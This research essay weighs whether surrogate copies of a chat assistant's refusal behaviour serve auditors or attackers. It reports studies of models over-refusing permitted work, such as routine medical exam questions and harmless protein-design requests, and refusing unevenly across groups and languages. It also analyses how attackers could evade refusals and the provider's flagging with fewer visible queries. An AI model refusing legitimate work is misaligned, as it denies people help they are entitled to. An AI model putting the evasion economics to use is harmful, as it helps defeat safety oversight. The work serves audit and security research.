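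In three dimensions, the shape in Goyal and Rademacher's proof is an octahedron with pyramids on some of its eight triangular faces, each shallow enough that the solid stays convex. A query in the space where a pyramid might be reveals only whether that one is there, so learning the exact shape takes eight queries. In 100 dimensions, the corresponding shape has 2¹⁰⁰ faces, or about 10³⁰. The proof then combines many such shapes into larger ones that overlap very little, so that even a rough copy requires knowing about a vast number of pyramids.

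An attacker at the centre of one of these solids doesn't need to know which pyramids are present. The octahedron's six corners are in the same place regardless, and no way out takes less effort than going just past a corner. In 100 dimensions there are 200 corners to check.

If refusal boundaries were like this, the argument's second premise would be doubtful. An attacker could find a gap with at most 1,000 direct queries and would have little reason to build a surrogate, unless refused queries put the attacker's account at risk.

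But the result depends heavily on how the attacker measures cost. If cost is straight-line distance, the emails at a given cost form a sphere instead of a diamond, and parts of the sphere bulge well beyond the flat surfaces between the corners. Finding the corners blocked then rules out much less. For the same 100 features and 10% tolerance, Nelson and colleagues' lower bound is about 10³⁷ queries for any method. The result also depends on which side of the boundary is convex. If the passing side is convex, the lowest-cost email that passes need not be at a corner, and the number of queries their method for that case needs grows roughly as the fifth power of the number of features. That growth is polynomial, but 100 features would still take on the order of ten billion queries, too many to be useful to a spammer.

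### Image classifiers

Neural networks can have boundaries of almost any shape, so these guarantees don't cover them. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) nevertheless evaded large image classifiers using only the classifier's final label, not its confidence. They took one image at a time and looked for a small change that altered its label. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, their search took an average of 1.2 million queries to settle on the smallest change it could find, but far fewer to find one that people would hardly notice.

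Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) report in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* that this first method needed over 100,000 queries to reliably find small changes, and that later methods cut that number by one to three orders of magnitude. Of the methods they measured on ResNet-50, the one that used the fewest queries took a median of 328 to get the change down to about 3% of the brightness range at any pixel. A standard image for that network consists of about 150,000 numbers, so a few hundred labels can't have revealed much of the boundary beyond the one place where the attack found it close to the image.

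This is evidence that evasion can take far less effort than reconstruction, even without convexity. But the setting favors the attacker, who can make a pixel slightly brighter without changing anything else.

### Whether the theory carries over to language models

Text has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a complete rewrite can preserve it. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to what counts as a failure. Turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack on an image classifier, so researchers require the altered picture to stay close to the original. A harmful answer from a language model is a failure however the request is worded, so attackers have no natural limit on how far they can depart from the original wording.

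The minimal adversarial cost of a request is undefined without an agreed distance. One could define cost as the quality an answer loses when the attacker disguises the request. Anthropic's tests on Claude Opus 4 suggest that this loss can be large. But an attacker can learn this cost only by getting an answer and judging it, and Rando and colleagues point out that people without expertise struggle to judge whether dangerous instructions would work. The search along the axes requires the attacker to choose a cost first and then write a request that has it. Nelson and colleagues acknowledged a similar difficulty for email, because a spammer has to send a real message and can't just pick a point in the feature space.

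Convexity is also doubtful. If an assistant refuses every wording of a dangerous question except one odd one, the refused side isn't convex, because the gap has refusals all around it. In the two-feature example, the filter might pass (4, 6) while blocking all four corners of the diamond. After testing the corners, the attacker would wrongly conclude that the filter blocks every change totalling 10 or less.

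Lowd and Meek described an extreme case in which a filter blocks every possible email except two. A spammer who knows one of them can find the other only by luck or by trying an exponential number of emails. With 100 yes-or-no features, there are about 10³⁰ to try. Reconstructing the filter takes almost no effort, because a copy that always predicts "blocked" is wrong about only two emails. Evasion is therefore not always easier than reconstruction. For a boundary with isolated gaps, a nearly perfect copy may take no effort to build and still be useless, like the surrogate with 99.5% fidelity.

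Real refusal boundaries probably lie somewhere between these cases. Without convexity, the attacker loses the guarantee, but an irregular boundary may also have many gaps, and an attacker who needs only one can then find it by trial and error. If 0.5% of random attempts hit a gap, finding one would take about 200 queries on average. Rando and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that automated searches over text were often close to random, and that human experts found many of the best attacks. More capable AI agents may have changed that since.

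Nelson and colleagues also assumed that the filter always gives the same verdict on the same input, but an assistant's responses can vary. Suppose an assistant gives an untypical response to 2% of queries. In a search of 1,000 queries, the chance that every response is typical is about two in a billion, and a single misleading response can send the search the wrong way. Asking each query five times and taking the majority verdict raises the chance of getting all 1,000 verdicts right to about 93%, but requires 5,000 queries. This randomness therefore multiplies the number of queries needed for evasion several times, which is a much smaller problem than the lack of a distance. However, repetition helps least close to the boundary, where most of the search's queries fall.

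Randomness also makes the attacker's task easier. If the assistant refuses a request 90% of the time, an accurate map with a sharp boundary would mark it as refused, but someone who keeps sending it will get an answer after ten tries on average. The same randomness does little harm to the auditor, who can average many responses into a refusal rate.

### Auditors who need one case and attackers who need many

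Both auditors and attackers can ask about rates or single cases, though we have so far linked rates to auditors and single cases to attackers. If a provider states that its medical assistant never gives out lethal doses, one response that does so refutes the statement. An auditor looking for that response has the same advantages and obstacles as an attacker. Someone checking whether a provider has fixed a reported gap also needs only one case, and already knows which request to send.

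Attackers may need more than one answer. Testers of Anthropic's classifiers found an attack that worked on most of their eight target questions but none that worked on all of them, so an attacker who needed all eight answers would have had a much harder time than one who needed only one. Similarly, if an assistant answers each request in a 20-step task 90% of the time, an attacker gets through the whole task without a refusal only 12% of the time.

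*Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) studies an attacker who needs this kind of coverage. The attacker sends a limited number of queries, then commits to a rule for altering inputs. The rule succeeds if it works on a fixed share, such as half, of the inputs that someone with complete knowledge of the classifier could exploit. The paper proves that the less predictable the boundary is in advance, the more queries the attacker needs.

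Their clearest example is a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest training example. On a simple two-dimensional task, the number of queries the attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. Each stretch of the boundary depends only on the examples near it, so what the attacker learns in one place helps little elsewhere. Nobody has proved anything similar for refusals, but a boundary that developers have patched one topic at a time could plausibly behave the same way. An attacker who wanted reliable answers across many topics would then have to learn much of the boundary, as an auditor does, and a surrogate would help them more than it would help someone looking for a single gap.

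## What an auditor gains from a surrogate

An auditor may want to know how often a system refuses requests it should answer, whether it treats some groups of people differently, what changed between two versions, where it departs from its provider's published policy, and whether it avoids certain topics without anyone having announced it. The auditor can partly answer all five questions by sending requests and reading the responses, if those responses are the same ones everyone else gets. The third premise of the argument depends on what a surrogate can add beyond this.

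### The false-refusal rate

Suppose an auditor has 100,000 harmless questions from patients, and the medical assistant would refuse 10% of them. To estimate that rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1.96 standard errors to equal 0.02. The standard error is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9/n, so

n = 1.96² × 0.09 / 0.02² ≈ 865 queries.

At two cents a query, roughly the most that Yao and colleagues paid to copy commercial assistants, this would cost about $17.

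Researchers have run large audits in this direct way. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested Fable 5 on four sets of written medical questions and four sets with images, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers. Fable 5 refused 222 of 1,273 questions (17.4%) in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It also refused 1,115 of 1,122 questions that listed symptoms and asked for the most likely rare diseases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused at most 0.4% of the questions in any written set.

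Of the exam questions that Fable 5 refused, 92.3% came from Step 1, the part on basic science, compared with 45.1% of those it answered. This implies that it refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and 3% of the rest.

A false-refusal rate depends on the questions used to measure it. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) recorded three refusals by Fable 5, all about neurodegeneration, in 610 mental-health conversations. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models wrote refusals to 0.4% to 2.8% of the prompts in one well-known test of false refusals and 15.2% to 45.2% in a newer, harder one. An auditor cannot use a surrogate to determine which set represents real patients.

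### Correcting a surrogate with real answers

If the auditor already has a surrogate, running it on all 100,000 questions takes very little compute. But its predictions alone can give a precise but wrong estimate. The simple surrogate described earlier predicts a refusal for every question about drug doses, so it would estimate the refusal rate at 12%, with a margin of error of only 0.2 points, although the true rate is 10%.

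Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a way to correct such an estimate with a small sample of real answers. Write f for the surrogate's prediction and Y for what the assistant does, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer. The corrected estimate is

(average of f over all N questions) − (average of f − Y over the n questions actually sent).

In the example, the first average is 12%. On the questions actually sent, the surrogate predicts about two points too many refusals, and subtracting those two points gives 10%. The 95% margin of error is

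1.96 × √(σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N),

where σ² denotes a variance. With N = 100,000 the second term hardly matters, so the number of queries depends on the variance of the surrogate's errors. The surrogate can be badly biased without biasing the corrected estimate, as long as the auditor chooses the n questions at random and has not used them to train it. A surrogate tends to fit its own training questions too well, which would make its errors look smaller than they are.

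A surrogate reduces the number of queries an auditor needs only if it is quite accurate. Suppose it disagrees with the assistant on 10% of questions, and half of these are refusals it failed to predict while the other half are answers it mistook for refusals. Then f − Y is +1 for 5% of questions, −1 for another 5% and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.10. The variance of the refusals is only 0.09, so using the surrogate raises the number of queries from 865 to about 960. If the disagreement falls to 5%, the variance halves and about 480 queries are enough.

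*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) removes the risk of doing worse by multiplying the surrogate's predictions by a weight λ, which the auditor estimates from the data. Setting λ = 0 gives simple counting without the surrogate, and λ = 1 gives the original method. With the best weight, the auditor needs 865 × (1 − ρ²) queries, where ρ is the correlation between the surrogate's predictions and the real outcomes. The best weights for the two surrogates above are about 0.44 and 0.72.

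| Surrogate | Fidelity | Queries, full weight | Queries, tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts an answer | 90% | 865 | 865 |
| Balanced errors | 90% | about 960 | about 695 |
| Balanced errors | 95% | about 480 | about 415 |
| Predicts refusal for all drug-dose questions | 94% | about 570 | about 445 |

The first two surrogates have the same fidelity, but only the second helps, and only once its weight is tuned. Reuter and Schulze's surrogate for ChatGPT was wrong on about 24% of the questions in a test set where ChatGPT refused about 31%. If its errors were balanced, using it at full weight would have raised the number of queries needed, while tuning the weight would have cut that number by about a fifth. Training it took 10,000 questions.

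Training costs can cancel the saving. Learning the drug-dose rule might take 200 queries, which brings the total in the last row to 645. That is still 220 fewer than counting, but at two cents per query the auditor saves less than $5. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, reduce the waste by using the same answers for both training and correction. They split the sample into parts and, for each part, check the predictions of a model trained on the others.

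The auditor may not need a surrogate even for this saving. When predictions are yes or no, the tuned method needs as many queries as an old survey technique, in which the auditor sorts the questions into two groups, measures the refusal rate in each and weights the rates by group size. An auditor who suspects that dose questions are the problem can sort them with a keyword search. A real pattern may also save fewer queries than the invented one. Sorting the licensing questions by exam step, the clearest pattern Okonkwo and colleagues found in them, would have cut queries by only about 13%.

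Savings matter more when each label is expensive. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the tuned estimator to AI evaluations that rely on human judgement. If a doctor has to read each response, at $10 a response, to decide whether the assistant withheld something the patient needed, 220 fewer responses would save $2,200. The auditor might also want a separate estimate for each of 50 medical topics, which would take more than 40,000 queries if the refusal rate was near 10% in all of them. However, a surrogate that predicts refusals well overall may not predict them within a topic. The drug-dose rule makes the same prediction for every dose question, so it would save no queries on that topic.

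Neither counting nor correction helps if the labels are wrong. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* measured GPT-5 mini's refusal rate as 32.8% by searching for typical opening phrases, but as 20.9% with a judge that assessed the whole response, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. A labelling error that shifts the refusal rate by 12 percentage points matters far more to auditors than a difference of a few hundred queries.

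### Differences between groups and languages

Comparing two groups takes more queries than measuring a single rate, because both rates are uncertain. If the assistant refuses about 10% of questions from each group, the auditor needs about 1,730 questions from each to estimate the difference to within two percentage points. The auditor needs far fewer queries when sending each question in two versions that differ only in who is asking or whom the question concerns. If switching versions changes the outcome for 4% of questions, 385 pairs, or 770 queries, are enough.

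*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used this design on political requests. Its 216 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity came in groups of three, with one request set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in an invented place. Within each group, only the city names and the word for the government changed. Four models developed in China refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of those about the foreign democracy and 28.5% of those about the invented place. Four models developed in the United States refused 22.9%, 0% and 0.3%, respectively. Since refusal rates were similar for the invented place and the foreign democracy, the models were reacting to China and not just to the mention of a place. The design can't show whether Chinese regulation caused this.

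Other audits have found large differences by language and identity:

- *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) sent GPT-5.2 neutral sentence templates about social groups. It refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili.
- *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) compared prompts that stated the user's identity with prompts written in a dialect. The odds of refusal were about 65 times lower with dialect, so a request refused half the time in the first form would be refused about 1.5% of the time in the second.
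- *VISTA* (2026) asked six models about photographs of people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time when the person was Asian and 49.1% when the person was Middle Eastern. Four of the six models refused hardly anyone.
- *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) varied the group that a harmful request targeted. Every model refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists.

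These figures don't all reflect the same kind of unfairness, because refusing to describe a photograph denies the user help, while refusing to write an insult protects the group it targets. Raw rates can also mislead when one group appears in harmful prompts more often than another, as *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found in public test sets.

An auditor can run a surrogate on thousands of versions of a question for almost nothing and see which changes seem to affect refusal. In Reuter and Schulze's simplest surrogate, several of the words that best predicted a refusal named social groups, which gives an auditor leads to follow. But these words may have predicted refusal only because they were common in hostile questions. To find out, an auditor would have to send ChatGPT the same questions with the group changed, which is the test an auditor without a surrogate would run anyway.

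Surrogates can also create false differences between groups or hide real ones. A surrogate trained only on standard English could not learn how dialect affects refusals. If it overestimated the refusal rate by three percentage points for one group and was accurate for the other, its predictions would show a three-point gap even if the true rates were equal. To correct this error, the auditor still has to sample real answers for both groups.

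*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) tested a surrogate for this purpose, though on HateBERT, a model that detects abusive language, rather than on a chat assistant's refusals. The researchers measured how HateBERT's accuracy differed between groups, then checked whether a surrogate showed the same gap. It did so only after about 500 to 750 queries, nearly as many as the paired test above would need in total. They decided not to use the surrogate to guide the audit.

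The choice of labels also matters. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the responses to political requests avoided the task without openly refusing, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2% in English. A surrogate trained to predict explicit refusals would count these deflections as answers and make the models look more helpful in Chinese than they were.

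### Changes between versions

An auditor can check whether a boundary has moved by sending the same list of requests to each new version of a model. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) did this in *RefusalBench* with three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. They wrote 141 protein-design requests and sent each one five times. The requests came in sets of three that shared the same task but used a protein from a harmless human source, a dangerous germ, or a strictly controlled organism or toxin.

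Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% of the harmless requests, up from 33.3% for Opus 4.6. Among 703 matched trials, 112 changed from an answer to a refusal and only one changed the other way. All three versions refused every request in the most dangerous category, so the extra refusals didn't improve safety there. Weidener and colleagues work for the company Applied Scientific Intelligence, and their requests cover only protein design. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) found that newer GPT and Claude models refused less than their predecessors on a different set of prompts.

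An auditor can check whether a system has changed more reliably by sending it the same list of requests again than by comparing a surrogate of each version. If each surrogate were wrong about 5% of requests, the two could disagree about as many as 10% even if the system had not changed. When resending the list, the auditor must also keep the setting the same. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate a pseudo-scientific claim in all 15 attempts through its website, but rated it without objection when the researchers used the developer interface.

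Surrogates become more useful once a provider has withdrawn the old version of a model, because stored answers cover only the questions auditors asked. Suppose that a year later, patients complain that the old medical assistant would not discuss a certain drug, and no auditor had asked about that drug. Auditors can no longer question the assistant and count its refusals, but a surrogate can at least predict what it would have done. This is the best evidence in this section against the third premise.

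A serious weakness of such a record is that no one can check its predictions against the original. The auditor can set aside some old answers and use them to correct the surrogate, but only for the kinds of questions those answers cover. Surrogates have done worst on new subjects, as Zhang and colleagues' results showed. A surrogate might support a claim that the old assistant generally refused questions about doses of strong painkillers, but it would be poor evidence that the assistant refused a particular patient.

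The stored answers are more useful than the surrogate because anyone can use them to train a better one later. Okonkwo and colleagues published their results in July 2026, before Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards in August. An auditor could resend the study's 222 refused exam questions to see directly how many of those refusals the update removed. The auditor would need a surrogate only for questions outside the study's sets.

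### Departures from the published policy

Once the auditor has decided which requests the policy allows, a surrogate can reduce the number of queries needed to collect examples of false refusals. With random harmless questions, the auditor needs about 1,000 queries to find 100 refusals by the medical assistant. If the auditor sends only questions about drug doses, two thirds of which the assistant refuses, it needs about 150.

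This is a much larger saving than in estimating the rate, and it could help an auditor who needs examples to show a provider or a court. But the examples would all concern drug doses and leave out the remaining fifth of the false refusals, which are scattered over other topics. The auditor might wrongly conclude that doses were the only problem. Some random questions are still necessary to find what the surrogate misses.

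Policies are often too vague to test clearly. Okonkwo and colleagues compared Fable 5's refusals with Anthropic's release documentation, which described safeguards against biology and chemistry requests that could help someone cause harm. The refused questions included routine exam questions that did not fit that description, so they concluded that either the safeguards reached well beyond their stated scope or something undocumented was blocking the questions. Anthropic later acknowledged a broad block on biology questions, which supports the first explanation.

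They also reported that none of the 1,945 refused questions went to another model, although the documentation said Claude Opus 4.8 would take over. This may not have departed from policy, since the other model takes over only for developers who have asked for it. A surrogate could not have shown whether the refusals departed from policy, because that depended on the developer's settings and the documentation.

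### Topics that nobody has announced

Auditors can't sample questions about a topic they haven't thought of. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such topics by having a model name subjects it might avoid, then using each one to find more. Because a model can be wrong about its own behaviour, they tested every candidate separately. The model wrote six requests for help related to the topic, then received them as ordinary requests. If it failed to write or carry out at least half of them, the topic counted as refused.

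The paper tests this search on Tulu 3 8B, an open model whose developers had published its safety training data. The data covered 36 kinds of request that the model should decline. With 1,000 prompts, the search found 30 of them according to the results table, or 31 according to the abstract. Asking the model to list its forbidden topics found 28 with fewer prompts, so the more elaborate method added little on this model.

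The search made a bigger difference on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, where it found refusals that asking for a list had not revealed. These were on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, including Taiwan, human rights and historical events. The search also found refusals in a version that Perplexity had retrained to remove this censorship. The full-precision model answered questions on all ten groups of political topics that a compressed copy refused. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the company's public service had been running the compressed copy, and the company fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

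Perplexity had tested the full-precision model before release and found it free of political censorship. A surrogate trained on that model's answers would not have refused either, because the refusals appeared only in the copy that users received. Rager and colleagues found them by querying that copy, but their method needs a feature that many commercial interfaces lack.

Surrogates are poorly suited to discovering forbidden topics because they learn from answers the auditor already has. A surrogate trained on medical questions can't be expected to predict that a system will refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. If the training data included a few political refusals, the auditor might be able to use the surrogate to find related subjects to test, but would have to find those first refusals another way. Okonkwo, Weidener, Liu, Rager and their respective colleagues did not train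 surrogates for the four large audits described here.

### Explaining refusals with a simpler model

An auditor who also wants to know why a system refuses can train a surrogate simple enough for people to read, such as a short list of rules, and treat the rules as an explanation. For a patient group, a rule such as "The assistant refuses questions about drug doses" is more useful than a spreadsheet of 1,000 responses.

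Auditors can build accurate surrogates of some medical systems quickly. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor examined models that estimate a patient's risk of death or dependency, taking a median of 16 minutes per audit. Its surrogates differed from the audited models by an average of 0.126 in log-odds, enough to turn a 10% risk into about 11%. A human analyst's surrogates differed by 0.186. But the audited models take a fixed set of inputs and return a number, so they are much easier to copy than a chat assistant's refusals.

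Even an accurate surrogate may be wrong about why the original model made its decisions. Cynthia Rudin (2019), a computer scientist, made this objection in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. A simple model can make nearly the same predictions as a complicated one while relying on different features. And if the simple model agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanation is wrong for the other 10%, and the person relying on it gets no warning. Rudin's solution was to use models that people can understand, but nobody knows how to build a capable chat assistant that way.

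The medical assistant shows how this can go wrong. Suppose that half of the 120 questions about drug doses come from people writing in their second language. The assistant refuses all 60 of theirs, but only 20 of the 60 from native speakers. The rule "it refuses questions about doses" correctly predicts the assistant's response to about 94% of all 1,000 questions, and adding "from people writing in a second language" raises that to about 96%. An auditor who saw only the first rule would miss the discrimination, even though that rule is almost as faithful as the second.

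A provider could choose the first rule on purpose. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) called this practice fairwashing. They trained black-box models whose decisions were unfair to one group, then searched for simple rule lists that closely imitated those decisions. Some of the accurate imitations looked much fairer than the original. A company could present such a list as an honest account of its system and cite the list's high fidelity as proof.

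An auditor who builds the surrogate independently avoids that kind of manipulation but can still pick the wrong rule by accident. Okonkwo and colleagues tested several explanations for Fable 5's refusals on rare diseases, and the type of disease fitted best. When they sent the refused cases again with a plainer prompt, Fable 5 still refused 99.7% of those from one source, which were mostly severe inherited disorders in children. It refused only 48.8% of those from another source, where the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. (The paper attributes these rates to the original prompt, but they add up to its total for the plainer one.) But Fable 5 answered two of three Marfan syndrome cases from a single source and refused the third, so the type of disease can't be the whole reason.

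An auditor tests an explanation by changing the supposed cause and querying the real system again. For the medical assistant, that means sending the same dose questions in fluent and less fluent English. If the refusals change with fluency, the first rule is a bad explanation despite its 94% fidelity. A surrogate can help the auditor choose which change to try, but the auditor can only confirm its effect by testing the assistant itself.

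## What an attacker gains from a surrogate

Attackers, like auditors, can confirm a surrogate's prediction only by sending the request to the real assistant, but a refusal hurts attackers more. An auditor gains a data point when the assistant refuses a harmless medical question, whereas an attacker whose harmful request is refused gains little and has shown the provider what the account is for. The argument's second premise is that a surrogate gives attackers something they couldn't get as easily another way, so it matters how much these refusals hurt them.

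### The cost of a flagged query

Debenedetti and colleagues argued that research on evasion had measured the wrong cost because it counted every query equally. Uploading a holiday photo to a social network costs a user almost nothing. Uploading one that the network's filter marks as forbidden can cost them the account. They therefore proposed to measure an attack by

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged

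Q_total is the total number of queries, and c₀ is the small cost of sending each one. Q_flagged is the number that the filter marks as forbidden, and c_flagged is the much larger extra cost of each of those. Whether a query counts as flagged depends only on the filter's decision, so a puppy photo that it wrongly blocks counts, but a forbidden photo that it lets through does not.

Facebook stopped users from posting for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, but let them put 1,000 photos in a single album. From published rules like these at Facebook and Twitter, the researchers guessed that a flagged query is 1,000 to 10,000 times as bad for an attacker as an ordinary one. The ratio for a chat assistant could be quite different and probably varies by topic. For example, a provider might close an account over one request about biological weapons but ignore fifty requests for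 song lyrics.

Existing attacks on image classifiers did poorly by this measure. In tests on ResNet-50, the classifier flagged between 50% and 84% of each attack's queries. Debenedetti and colleagues designed variants that made 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, usually by sending more harmless ones instead. The largest reduction, from 4,975 flagged queries to 686, took about 1.7 million unflagged queries, roughly 350 times as many as the original attack. If a flagged query costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one, that variant cuts the total cost only to about half. At 10,000 times, it cuts the cost to about a sixth.

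In a test on a commercial detector of adult images, the better of two attacks depended on the measure used. The older attack needed 225 queries and the new variant needed 311, but the detector flagged 172 of the older attack's queries and 79 of the variant's. The older attack is better if flagged and unflagged queries count equally. But if a platform closes an account after seven flagged queries, the older attack uses up 25 accounts and the new one uses up 12.

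These savings may not carry over to chat assistants, because they come from changing an image in tiny steps, and text has no equivalent. But the cost formula applies to any system whose provider counts flagged queries.

### Searching out of the provider's sight

A surrogate lets an attacker make most failed attempts where the provider can't see them. Suppose an attacker has many candidate requests, 1 in 1,000 of which is a gap, and the provider flags every request it refuses. Without a surrogate, the attacker submits an average of 1,000 requests for each success, and 999 of them are flagged.

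Now suppose the attacker has a surrogate that passes 80% of gaps and 5% of everything else. Out of 100,000 candidates, 100 are gaps, and the surrogate passes 80 of them. It also passes 4,995 of the other 99,900. That leaves 5,075 candidates to submit, so the attacker finds a gap about once every 63 submissions. The surrogate scores about 1,250 candidates for each success, but it runs on the attacker's own computer, where the provider can't count them.

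Training the surrogate also takes queries, and the provider may flag some of them. If training takes 3,600 queries, as many as Yao and colleagues used for one of their copies of ChatGPT, and the provider flags half of them, the attacker has made 1,800 flagged queries before the first attack. Each success then takes about 937 fewer flagged queries than it would without the surrogate. After one success, the attacker has made about 1,860 flagged queries, compared with 999 without the surrogate. After two, the totals are about 1,925 with the surrogate and 1,998 without it, so the surrogate has begun to reduce the total. After ten, they are about 2,420 and 9,990.

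An attacker who needs only one gap would therefore do better without training a surrogate. Improving the surrogate wouldn't change this, since even a perfect one could save at most 999 flagged queries on the first gap, and training it would still have used 1,800. But if someone else has already published a trained surrogate, the attacker uses no queries on training and saves about 937 flagged queries on the first success. The same is true for every attacker in a group that shares a surrogate, except the one who trained it.

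The result depends mostly on how rare gaps are. The table keeps the same surrogate and the same training cost.

| Share of candidates that are gaps | Submissions per success without a surrogate | Submissions per success with one | Success at which training has paid off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10 | 1.6 | 214th |
| 1 in 200 | 200 | 13 | 10th |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 63 | 2nd |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 626 | 1st |

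A surrogate helps an attacker most against a system with very few gaps, which is also where a provider has the most to lose. It is nearly useless against a weakly defended system, such as the small open models on which Larsen often needed only a couple of tries.

However, rare gaps also make a good surrogate harder to train. If half of the 3,600 training queries are harmful requests and 1 in 1,000 of those is a gap, the training data contains about two gaps. At 1 in 10,000, it probably contains none. A surrogate can't learn what gaps look like in general from two examples, so it would pass 80% of them only if they resembled something it had already learned. Gaps are mistakes by the target, and Oliynyk and colleagues' image copies matched their targets least well on the targets' mistakes, which is a bad sign for the surrogate.

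Zhang and colleagues' experiments give a more realistic idea of a surrogate's accuracy. On new questions, their surrogates picked the wording that drew more harmful output 69–79% of the time. If the scores for gaps and non-gaps follow bell curves of equal width, the surrogate in the example would rank a random gap above a random non-gap about 96% of the time. A surrogate that did so 79% of the time and passed the same 5% of non-gaps would pass only about 31% of gaps, so the attacker would need about 164 submissions per success instead of 63.

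That is still far fewer than 1,000, and the attacker would make up for the training at the third success instead of the second. The number of flags during training makes a much bigger difference. Zhang and colleagues trained each surrogate on 90,000 answers to harmful questions. If a provider flagged half of those, an attacker would need 54 successes to make up for the flags. Even this estimate may be too favourable to the attacker, because Zhang and colleagues compared wordings of the same question and left out the closest pairs.

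### How a search exploits the surrogate's errors

So far, the surrogate has only filtered random candidates. An attacker would more likely search for the requests with the highest predicted chance of success, which makes the surrogate's errors much more damaging.

Suppose an assistant answers each of 1,000 wordings of a request 20% of the time, and the surrogate's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 36%. An attacker who picks that wording expects it to work more than a third of the time, but it works 20% of the time, like all the others, because the search has only found the surrogate's largest overestimate. Searching a million wordings would raise the highest estimate to about 44% and leave the true rate at 20%.

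*When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (2026) discusses the same problem in engineering design, where researchers use surrogates to score millions of candidates that would be too expensive to test. Options chosen for their high estimates tend to turn out worse than estimated, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. A high estimate usually still carries some information, because wordings do differ in how often they work. But the harder the attacker searches, the more of the winning estimate is error.

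In the break-even example, the surrogate passed 5% of non-gaps. If the attacker's search concentrated on requests that the surrogate wrongly passes, the surrogate might pass half of the non-gaps found, along with all of the gaps. The attacker would then need about 500 submissions per success and would lose nearly half of the saving in submissions.

The advantage an attacker gains from a surrogate can disappear altogether. *Stealthy Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Benign Data Mirroring* (Mu, He and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks that worked 96–100% of the time on some surrogates and never worked on the target. An attacker who relied on those surrogates would have done worse than someone choosing requests at random.

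The attacker can correct the surrogate by testing the prompts it rates most likely to succeed on the real assistant, then retraining it on the results. But each failed test is a flagged query, so the correction brings back some of the flagged queries the surrogate was meant to avoid. The attacker also has to repeat the work whenever the provider changes the assistant. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* treats trust in a surrogate as temporary because retraining or a shift in the data can invalidate it.

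Auditors estimating a refusal rate are less exposed to this problem because they can use a random sample of real answers to correct the surrogate's average error. That correction is of little use to an attacker, who picks the requests on which the surrogate is most likely to overestimate the chance of compliance.

### What surrogates have added in experiments

Researchers have compared attacks with and without surrogates on simpler systems. In *The Power of MEME*, Rigaki and Garcia (2023) attacked malware detectors that returned only a yes or no, using surrogates trained with 2,048 queries. They report that these attacks evaded the detectors 32–73% of the time and beat the other methods tested on all but one target. This is good evidence that a surrogate can help when the target reveals only its verdict. The surrogates agreed with their targets on 97–99% of files, but many evasions still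 failed, so such agreement guarantees little on the inputs an attacker cares about.

It matters whether a surrogate helps because it copies the target or just because it is a similar model to practise on. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) measured the two effects separately for image classifiers, beginning with models that had never seen the target's answers. On handwritten digits, one attack needed an average of 1,610 queries per success without these models and 282 with them. On small colour photographs, the average fell from 1,203 to 276.

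When the researchers retrained the models on the answers the target gave during the attack, the average number of queries fell further on digits, from 282 to 194, but rose on photographs, from 276 to 459. They suspected that the answers were too similar to one another to improve the models much. Most of the saving had come from ordinary models the attacker already had, even though this target returned its confidence scores, which reveal more than a refusal does.

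The practice models helped much less when they differed from the target in an important way. Against a photograph classifier trained to resist attacks, ordinary models reduced the average number of queries only from 2,632 to 2,532, while models with similar training reduced it by about 20%.

Something similar seems to hold for language models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) reports that attacks transfer better between models with similar internal representations, and that training a surrogate on the target's answers to about 52,000 harmless prompts improved transfer further.

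This changes the break-even calculation, because harmless prompts are rarely flagged. If one flagged query counts as 1,000 ordinary ones, 52,000 harmless queries count as 52 flagged ones. A surrogate trained on harmless queries would break even on the first success in the example, if it worked as well as the one trained on refusals. Debenedetti and colleagues had expected training to require many flagged queries, because a surrogate would need examples from both sides of the boundary, but they did not measure this.

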